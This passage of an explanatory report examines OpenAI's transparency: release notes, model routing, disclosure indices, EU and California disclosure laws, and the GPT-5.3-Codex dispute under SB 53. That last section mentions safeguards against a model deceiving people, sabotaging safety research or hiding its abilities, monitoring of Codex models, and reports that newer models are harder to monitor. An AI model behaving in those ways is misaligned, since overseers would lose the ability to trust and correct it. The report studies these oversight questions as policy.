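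Willison (2025) found the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second is one of the most informative documents OpenAI has published about post-training since InstructGPT, but it omits how heavily OpenAI weighted each reward signal and how the model scored before and after the change. Another developer could learn from it to watch for the same mistake, but couldn't reproduce the training.

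OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also admitted that it hadn't included enough information in its release notes. It said it would announce even subtle changes and explain the known limitations of each update.

### What release notes tell users now

OpenAI has only partly kept the promise about announcements. On 7 June 2025 it listed known problems with an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice, including unexpected changes in pitch and occasional sounds resembling advertisements. A day earlier it had announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini released less than a week before, after automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content. But the release notes have no entry for the original release of that version. Entries for several 2026 updates to GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3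 Instant describe improvements in style without listing any limitations.

OpenAI also changes how long its models think. On 10 January 2026 it shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking settings and, by mistake, the "Extended" setting too. It restored Extended on 4 February and explained the changes in a release note dated the same day. For those 25 days, people who had chosen Extended for more thorough answers got less reasoning than before.

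Since GPT-5's release in August 2025, ChatGPT users may also not know which model is answering. OpenAI made GPT-5 an "auto-switching system" in which a router chooses a model for each request, although paying users could select one themselves. OpenAI later used the router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. In October 2025 it began sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead, because it found that this model handled them equally well and answered faster.

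OpenAI explained this switching between models in its release notes and said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but users have to suspect a switch before they ask. The switch can matter because GPT-5 Thinking followed the Spec more closely than GPT-5 Instant in OpenAI's tests. Someone who complains about an answer may not know which model gave it, and so which test results apply.

ChatGPT can switch models for other reasons too. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini instead. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models that month, it moved existing conversations to newer models. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* warned that some subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra in a default setting instead of GPT-6.1 Sol.

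Developers have more control if they use a fixed version of a model in the API. In March 2025 OpenAI distinguished between chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to the newest version, and a dated model that would receive the improvements later. Developers using a dated version could test the new one before switching. The sycophantic update was available only in ChatGPT when it launched, so developers could keep using an older version. However, some API models change along with ChatGPT. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant in both places at once.

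OpenAI also keeps a dated changelog of new models and features in the API. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 15 days after confirming the date, but left it in the API for the time being. Researchers could still rerun experiments on it through the API, while ChatGPT users could no longer choose it to compare its answers with a newer model's.

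## Measuring the change: two studies of disclosure

OpenAI now publishes far more about how its models should behave than it did in 2020, but far less about how it makes them. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure this change. One compared OpenAI's documents on its first four GPT models, subject by subject. The other has scored OpenAI and its competitors three times since 2023 on a list of 100 questions.

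### Nine documents, from GPT-1 to GPT-4

Xu and Mustafaraj, of Wellesley College, read nine documents from 2018 to 2023. These were the main paper or report on each model, the model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3, the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's report on GPT-2's staged release, and a 2021 paper on GPT-3's limitations and effects on society. They also compared four versions of OpenAI's usage policies from the Internet Archive, and used OpenAI's change log to trace older ones.

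They looked for nine subjects. For each one, they asked whether OpenAI gave comprehensive information, whether it explained it clearly, and whether it showed awareness of the consequences for society, including by justifying anything it withheld. They describe their findings in words, without scores.

| Subject | How disclosure changed |
|---|---|
| People and organisations involved | More, from a list of authors to three pages of credits |
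| Development | More up to GPT-3, then far less |
| Decision to release | Detailed for GPT-2, little since |
| Limitations | Much more |
| Measures to make the model safer | None at first, then proposals, then measures in use |
| Why the model behaves as it does | Little throughout |
| Intended uses | More |
| Monitoring and enforcement | More, with few details |
| Effects on society | Much more, with little evidence from real use |

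The GPT-3 paper spends about a page and a half, or 3.6% of its length, on the model's limitations. The GPT-4 report spends 17 pages on them, or 36.2%. Coverage of harm to society grew from five pages (11.9%) to 17 (36.2%). Xu and Mustafaraj counted the same 17 pages under both subjects because OpenAI discussed the model's faults together with the harm they could cause.

If 17 pages are 36.2% of the GPT-4 report, the total is about 47 pages, so the researchers seem to have left out much of the appendices. With all 98 pages included, the share is about 17%. Omitting the architecture and the data also raises the share of a report that is about risk. The number of pages on risk, which grew more than tenfold, is therefore better evidence than the percentage.

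OpenAI sometimes published more about its checks without making them stricter. According to the change log, in October 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring customers to get approval before launching an application, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register it. It then described its monitoring more fully in the GPT-4 system card, but did not disclose how accurate its automated classifiers were or what rules its human reviewers followed.

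Xu and Mustafaraj acknowledge that their choice of subjects and their judgements were subjective. They also left out blog posts, most research papers, and the models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which affects at least one finding. They describe OpenAI's reasons for how it released GPT-3 as much more opaque than its reasons for GPT-2, but OpenAI had given three reasons in a blog post for choosing an API. Leaving out InstructGPT also makes the fall in technical detail look more sudden than it was. Neither problem changes the main result, because the drop in information about development between the GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report is too large to depend on fine judgements.

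### How the Index awards points

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers many companies, so readers can see whether OpenAI is unusual. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. In the 2025 edition, 34 of the 100 questions, or indicators, concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release.

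Each question comes with notes on what counts as an answer and an example of a good one. A company gets one point or none for each question. Two members of the team score every answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its scores and can object, correct its answers or disclose more. According to Wan and colleagues, scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this stage in 2025.

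For the first edition, in October 2023, the team gathered public information itself. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same 100 questions, but the companies submitted their own reports, which could include information they had never published.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | OpenAI's score | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 48 | GPT-4 |
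| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 49 | GPT-4 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 35 | o3 |

OpenAI went from 11 points above the average in 2023 to 9 below it in 2024, although its own score hardly changed, because other companies had used their reports to disclose more. Its score then fell 14 points between the second and third editions.

The Index began seven months after GPT-4's release, so it can't show how much OpenAI reduced its disclosure after GPT-3. About two-thirds of the questions were about subjects other than a model's size, data and compute, so GPT-4 scored 48 even though OpenAI had refused to disclose any of the three.

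### One point out of 34

Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the Index, has published OpenAI's 2025 answers on o3 and the score for each. The points are spread very unevenly.

| Part of the Index | Questions | OpenAI | Average company | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the model | 34 | 1 | 9.2 | 34 |
| The model and its release | 30 | 13 | 13.8 | 28 |
| After release | 36 | 21 | 17.8 | 33 |

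OpenAI scored 34 points on the last two parts combined, slightly above the average of 31.6. Its total is below average only because it scored a single point on the first part. That point came from the first 29 questions, which cover data and computing resources.

OpenAI earned that point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how to keep it out. Website owners can add an instruction to a file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers what they may collect, or block the internet addresses that GPTBot uses. The explanation helps owners keep their sites out of future training data, but it doesn't tell them whether OpenAI used those sites to train o3.

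OpenAI came closer to earning a point on the question of how it acquired its data. The team asked which methods a developer had used, such as crawling the web, reusing existing datasets or generating text with other models. OpenAI submitted the sentence from o3's system card that names three broad sources. The scorers found this unclear and gave no point, which seems strict but fair. "Publicly available" information could come from a crawler or from someone else's dataset, and the sentence doesn't make clear whether OpenAI used text generated by other models.

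The question on data size was much simpler. A developer had to give the amount of each type of data to one significant figure, such as 4 trillion tokens of text. For o3, OpenAI answered "Not disclosed". The GPT-3 paper would have easily met this requirement. Its compute figure would have earned the point for training compute, which OpenAI withheld for o3 as well.

### OpenAI and its competitors

The 2025 scores ranged from 14 to 95. This table shows some of them, with the 2024 score where the company has one.

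| Company and 2025 model | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | Company |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI, o3 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | Index team |
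| xAI, Grok 3 | – | 14 | Index team |
| Midjourney, V7 | – | 14 | Index team |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues also give scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but their average of 40.69 is correct only if Anthropic scored 46 and Meta 31.

IBM answered all 34 questions on what went into its model. It published an estimated cost of $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. A model this cheap is probably easier to be open about than one of OpenAI's.

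Anthropic is a better comparison because it sells similar products to similar customers. It earned 33 of OpenAI's 35 points. For the other two points, OpenAI gave fuller terms for its rewards to people who report security flaws and had a clearer policy on deleting users' data. Anthropic also earned 13 points that OpenAI did not. It did better on usage, for example, because it had published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. But it earned at most three of the 34 points for what goes into a model, and it said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 questions. OpenAI's silence on data and compute is therefore close to normal among its nearest competitors.

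Meta had the highest score in 2023, at 54, and the second-largest fall between 2024 and 2025. It published no technical report for Llama 4. In 2024 it disclosed the number and type of chips it used for training, but in 2025 it disclosed only the type and the total hours. It released the weights of both models but documented the later one less.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first card about three weeks later. The Index accounts for such delays by giving a point to companies that published their risk tests at the time of release. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs earned that point. OpenAI has also published some cards late, but it published o3's on launch day.

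### How much of OpenAI's fall is real

The 2024 and 2025 scores don't measure quite the same thing. The 2025 edition replaced 55 of the 100 questions, adapted 36 and kept 9. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that the new edition made several questions stricter, so that companies earn points only for useful information. For example, an earlier question rewarded any description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". The new one asks which capabilities the developer specifically trained the model to have.

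The set of companies scored also changed. The average score of the eight companies with two scores in the table fell from about 53 to about 47, so most of the 17-point drop in the overall average seems to come from the change in companies. That change doesn't explain the fall in OpenAI's own score.

A fairer test compares OpenAI's answers on questions that hardly changed. In the Index's May 2024 report on GPT-4, OpenAI earned several points that it lost in 2025.

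| Subject | GPT-4, 2024 | o3, 2025 | Was the 2025 question harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provided the hardware | 1 | 0 | No |
| All the stages of training | 1 | 0 | No |
| The purpose of each stage | 1 | 0 | No |
| How the developer filters data | 1 | 0 | Yes, it covers all processing, not only harmful content |
| Protection of data workers | 1 | 0 | Yes, it also asks about pay and location |

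The first three rows are real losses of information. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the provider for GPT-4 but named no provider for o3. When the team asked for o3's training stages, OpenAI's reply mentioned using ten times more compute for reinforcement learning but didn't describe the stages. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because GPT-4's answers might not have met the new questions' requirements either.

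Wan and colleagues give another example. For GPT-4, OpenAI had explained how its reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage policies with warnings, suspensions and bans. In 2025, it answered the same question with one sentence about refusing to generate images, and got no point. But elsewhere in the same report, it mentioned live monitoring and action against accounts. Part of this loss may therefore come from how OpenAI filled in the form.

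The effort a company makes affects its score. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Some of the gap exists because secretive companies are less likely to take part, but a company that writes its own report can also publish facts that the team could not have found. OpenAI wrote its own report in both years, so refusing to take part doesn't explain the fall in its score. It may have put less work into the second report.

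Google, Amazon and Anthropic faced the same new questions and lost between 2 and 6 points. If the harder questions lowered OpenAI's score by about as much, 8 to 12 points of its 14-point fall remain unexplained. This is a crude estimate, because the other three may have offset their losses on the harder questions by disclosing more elsewhere. Among the six companies in all three editions, OpenAI had the second-highest score in 2023 and the second-lowest in 2025. The exact size of its fall means little, but OpenAI very likely became less open relative to its competitors.

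A point also doesn't show that a disclosure is true or useful. OpenAI earned one for its summaries of o3's reasoning, although customers can't read the reasoning itself. It earned another for helping people detect machine-made content because images from a tool that o3 can use carry a digital label, but the label doesn't help a teacher tell whether o3 wrote an essay. On some questions, such as the one on protecting whistleblowers, a company can earn the point by stating that it has no policy.

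Every point has the same weight, so naming a crawler counts as much as disclosing the size of the whole training dataset. The Index score also can't reflect that the GPT-6 Astra card dropped that sentence on broad sources, because the sentence had earned no point for o3.

The research centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and one of the Index's researchers joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say that the team had finalised the scores before the researcher moved and that the partnerships didn't affect the scores. Readers can partly check this, because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports on all 13 companies.

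No 2026 edition of the Index seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The paper Wan and colleagues published in a journal that year is the 2025 edition. The Index therefore has no score for GPT-5 or GPT-6. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more recent but narrower, covering how 13 organisations publicly document their models' effects. It describes progress as uneven and warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on information that companies share in private.

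## Disclosure required by law, 2025–2026

The Index scores what companies choose to disclose. Since August 2025, the European Union has required every company that offers a general-purpose AI model there to publish a summary of the model's training data. Two California laws, one on training data and one on safety, took effect in January 2026. These laws have revealed facts that OpenAI's recent system cards omit, but no law among them requires OpenAI to publish the size of its models or the amount of compute used to train them.

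### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires each developer to prepare four documents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026): technical documentation, information for companies that build the model into their own products, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Only the summary has to be public. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

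The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these rules, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so for a year a company could ignore the duty without risking a fine. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

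The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a standard form that companies have to use. The form covers every stage of training and separates public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and everything else. The Commission wanted it to help copyright holders enforce their rights, people find out about the use of their personal data, and researchers study a model's likely flaws.

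The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, and it let companies leave out a lot:

- They don't have to give the share of each source in the training data.
- They give the total amount of text, images, audio and video by choosing one of three very broad ranges for each.
- They don't have to name the publishers that license content to them.
- They have to name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them.

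The form's middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The five datasets in the GPT-3 paper total 499 billion tokens, so GPT-3 would fall in the same range as a model trained on 20 times as much data and another trained on about one five-hundredth as much. Open Future, a European think tank whose proposals influenced the form, had asked for precise figures. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for reducing the level of detail.

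### OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI ticked the highest range for all four kinds of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, 1 million hours of audio and 1 million hours of video. These ranges have no upper limit, so the true amounts could be many times larger.

The audio and video figures are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI states that transcripts represent part of this material but doesn't give the proportion. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech is about 9 billion words, or roughly 12 billion tokens. Transcripts of that much audio would add about 0.1% to 10 trillion tokens of text, but training on the sound itself would be very different.

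**Public datasets.** OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, as a source of text. The Commission requires a company to name every "large" public dataset, meaning one that supplies more than 3% of the public data of its kind. OpenAI ticked boxes to show that it also used public datasets of images, audio and video, but it named none of them. If OpenAI followed the rule, no dataset supplied more than 3% of its public image data, so it must have used at least 34 public image datasets (33 at 3% each make only 99%). The same applies to audio and to video. This is possible, but the list seems more likely to be incomplete.

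OpenAI also doesn't say which releases of Common Crawl it used. Common Crawl publishes new releases regularly, and a website owner who knew which ones OpenAI used could check whether they contained a particular page.

**Licensed data.** The Commission asks whether the company has signed commercial licences with copyright holders, with boxes for "Yes" and "No". OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. It explained that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to private archives, or both. This doesn't show whether OpenAI paid anyone for permission to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have a legal reason to avoid a plain "Yes". It argues in the American copyright cases that training is fair use, and authors could cite such licences as evidence that a market for training data exists.

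OpenAI says it collected crawled web pages from approximately 2018 to December 2025, and it names one crawler, GPTBot. But it first published GPTBot's name in August 2023, so website owners couldn't have blocked it by name during most of that period. OpenAI also says it filtered out some websites that persistently infringe copyright, using a US government list of piracy sites as a signal. This is a change from GPT-3, which it trained on books from LibGen.

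**User data.** OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained GPT-5.5 on people's interactions with that model, and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, such as ChatGPT and Codex. The "No" is unsurprising because few people can use a model before its training is finished, but someone who read only that answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations.

**Synthetic data.** OpenAI used GPT-5.4 and other models to generate training examples, particularly for languages and tasks where other data is scarce. Some of these models came from other companies, which OpenAI doesn't name.

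**Other data.** OpenAI and its suppliers also created data specifically for training. For example, experienced professionals produced examples of the kind of work they do.

### The missing domain names

The most important gap concerns the websites that OpenAI crawled. The Commission asks companies to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken from each, and suggests that they could provide the list as a downloadable file.

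OpenAI's answer instead lists kinds of website, including academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, "community and general-interest sites" and regional portals. The owner of a newspaper or forum can't tell from this whether their site was a major source.

OpenAI's answer doesn't appear to meet the requirement, because the form requires a list of domain names and the instructions beside the question give the format. OpenAI could point to the Commission's explanation, which describes this part of the form as a summary "in a summarised narrative form", but a footnote to that phrase repeats that the list is required. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of the 10% rule was unclear to companies.

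In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin reported that none of the competing companies they assessed had named the specific websites they crawled either. Even if a company published the list, the owner of a smaller website would often need to ask the company directly whether it had crawled the site. The Commission recommends that companies answer such questions, but it doesn't require them to.

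### Late publication and repeated answers

Under the Commission's guidance, a summary should appear no later than the model. GPT-5.5 reached the EU market on 23 April 2026, but its summary is marked "v1" and dated 29 July, 97 days later. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is also a first version, dated 30 July, which was 231 days after that model's release and three days before enforcement began.

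The date on each form is that of its "last update", so OpenAI could have posted an earlier text under the same version number. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, already stated in June that the company published such summaries. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported finding none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. GPT-5.2 had been on sale for almost three months by then, so a summary first posted between March and June would have been late for that model.

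GPT-5 came out five days after the duty began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* objected that OpenAI had published only a very brief description of the data in the model's card, much as it had for earlier models. OpenAI finished the summary for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began and one day before releasing the model. This suggests that the start of enforcement mattered more to OpenAI than the start of the duty.

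The three summaries are almost identical apart from a few entries.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU release | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Date of summary | 30 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
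| Date given for latest data | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Crawling period | 2018 to August 2025 | 2018 to December 2025 | March 2013 to May 2026 |
| OpenAI models named as sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

The differences between OpenAI's disclosures show that it used more video to train GPT-5.5 than GPT-5.2, but not how much more. They also show that it used each generation of models to help train the next.

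OpenAI doesn't explain why it changed the start of the crawling period to March 2013, before the company was founded in December 2015. The Commission wants companies to list existing public datasets separately, so this entry should cover only pages that OpenAI collected or had someone collect for it. OpenAI may have bought older crawls or reported when the pages were created rather than when they were collected.

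OpenAI writes that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026. This does not rule out that it collected other data later, so the date of the latest data is uncertain.

These forms still contain information that OpenAI dropped from Astra's system card. The European form for Astra, dated a day before the card, lists ChatGPT and Codex as sources of user data and confirms that OpenAI used partners' data, synthetic data and a web crawler. Without the law, the public would probably know less about Astra's data than it knew about GPT-5.6's.

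### How useful are the summaries?

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) develops a method for grading these public summaries for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The AI Accountability Lab uses this method in its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, to grade each summary separately for transparency and usefulness.

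| Summary | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

OpenAI's other three graded summaries also received C+ and D+. The low grade for usefulness makes sense, since an author who reads that OpenAI used "other text" from public sources still can't tell whether to object, ask for payment or sue. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such policies often miss their aims because they draw too little on research into what makes disclosure effective.

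By early December 2026 the tracker listed 80 summaries, and 46 models for which the researchers thought a summary was required but couldn't find one. Four of those 46 are OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, gpt-oss and the video generator Sora 2. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna and may believe it also covers Sol and Terra. The Commission lets models share a summary if the contents are identical, but the summary should list every model it covers. OpenAI's phrase about "all subsequent releases" in a model's lifecycle doesn't name them.

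A summary may exist even if its entry is missing. The researchers complained that summaries were very hard to find, and noted that OpenAI put its own on a general help page, away from its other model documents. They also found none for IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2, although IBM had topped the 2025 transparency index with an earlier Granite model.

### California and New York

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to develop any generative AI system that they have released or substantially changed since January 2022 and made available to Californians. It therefore covers older models such as GPT-4, for which the EU summaries aren't due until August 2027.

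AB 2013 requires developers to disclose 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a general range is allowed), the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. Developers must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. OpenAI's European form for GPT-5.5 describes filters to reduce personal information but doesn't state whether copyrighted works remain in the data. AB 2013 doesn't require domain names, so the European law would reveal more about web pages if companies followed it fully.

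SB 53, a safety law, took effect on the same day. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, it requires major AI companies to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and not to make misleading statements about whether they have done so. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

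The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report with each new model that covers its intended uses, its catastrophic risks and the role of outside testers. OpenAI's system cards already covered these subjects, so the law mainly keeps OpenAI from dropping them. The report doesn't have to include training compute, even though compute determines whether the law applies.

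OpenAI has also written a Frontier Governance Framework for the new laws. According to the company's *EU AI Act* page, as updated in September, the framework explains how OpenAI's safety practices fit legal requirements such as the EU's code of practice. It builds on the Preparedness Framework, which began as a voluntary policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days for most incidents. The New York law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, so OpenAI hasn't yet had to file anything under it.

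### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive proof that the model reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

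Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the extra safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for on models with this rating. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its own framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

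OpenAI answered that the critics had misread the framework. In a note in the system card, it wrote that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards when OpenAI used it internally. It had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, and it promised to clarify the wording.

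Both parts of this defence have problems. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the original text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, but OpenAI instead explained what it had intended. The duty to follow a framework is weak if the company can decide what its own rules mean after a release.

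The second part depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied instead on proxies and staff judgement. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre also found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. Improvement alone doesn't show that the model had long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had not defined how much autonomy would count.

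OpenAI had some protection. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex models for several months and saw little sign of misbehaviour. But the monitoring took place after the models were used, and OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm as a full safeguard would.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI had tightened its internal controls by September, but the change may have had little to do with the dispute, because the Hugging Face attack had happened in the meantime.

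The critics built their case by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published. Before 2026, OpenAI could have treated any difference between them as a change of policy, but under SB 53 such a difference could be an offence.

### What only regulators and customers can see

The most detailed information required by these laws never reaches the public.

| Information | Public | Companies building on the model | Regulators |
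|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Not required | Required in the EU, with protection for trade secrets | EU, on request |
| Training compute and energy | Not required | Not required | EU, on request |
| Training data | General summaries in the EU and California | Types and origins, in the EU | Fuller account in the EU, on request |
| Tests for catastrophic risk | Summary in California | Same as the public | Fuller account in the EU |
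| Risks from models used inside the company | General approach only, in California | Same as the public | Regular summaries in California |
| Serious incidents | No general duty to publish | Same as the public | EU and California |

The first two rows cover much of what OpenAI has withheld since GPT-4, and European officials can now ask for it. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can request documents through an online form, but the Act lets OpenAI protect confidential business information when it replies. Authors, academics and ordinary users have no similar right.

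Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that the AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said officials had asked more than 30 companies about copyright. These companies hadn't published a data summary or hadn't answered earlier informal questions. The Commission separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, and OpenAI didn't immediately reply when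 Euractiv asked whether it was one of them.

Incident reports also go to officials first. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack but filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the later incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be, so the missing report isn't necessarily a violation. The public found out about the missing report when a Commission spokesperson confirmed it to a journalist.

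In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had disclosed in Astra's system card.

Officials can learn more than the public this way, but they still depend heavily on what companies tell them. Martino Lena points out that developers partly set their own criteria for what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups similarly complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results for itself.
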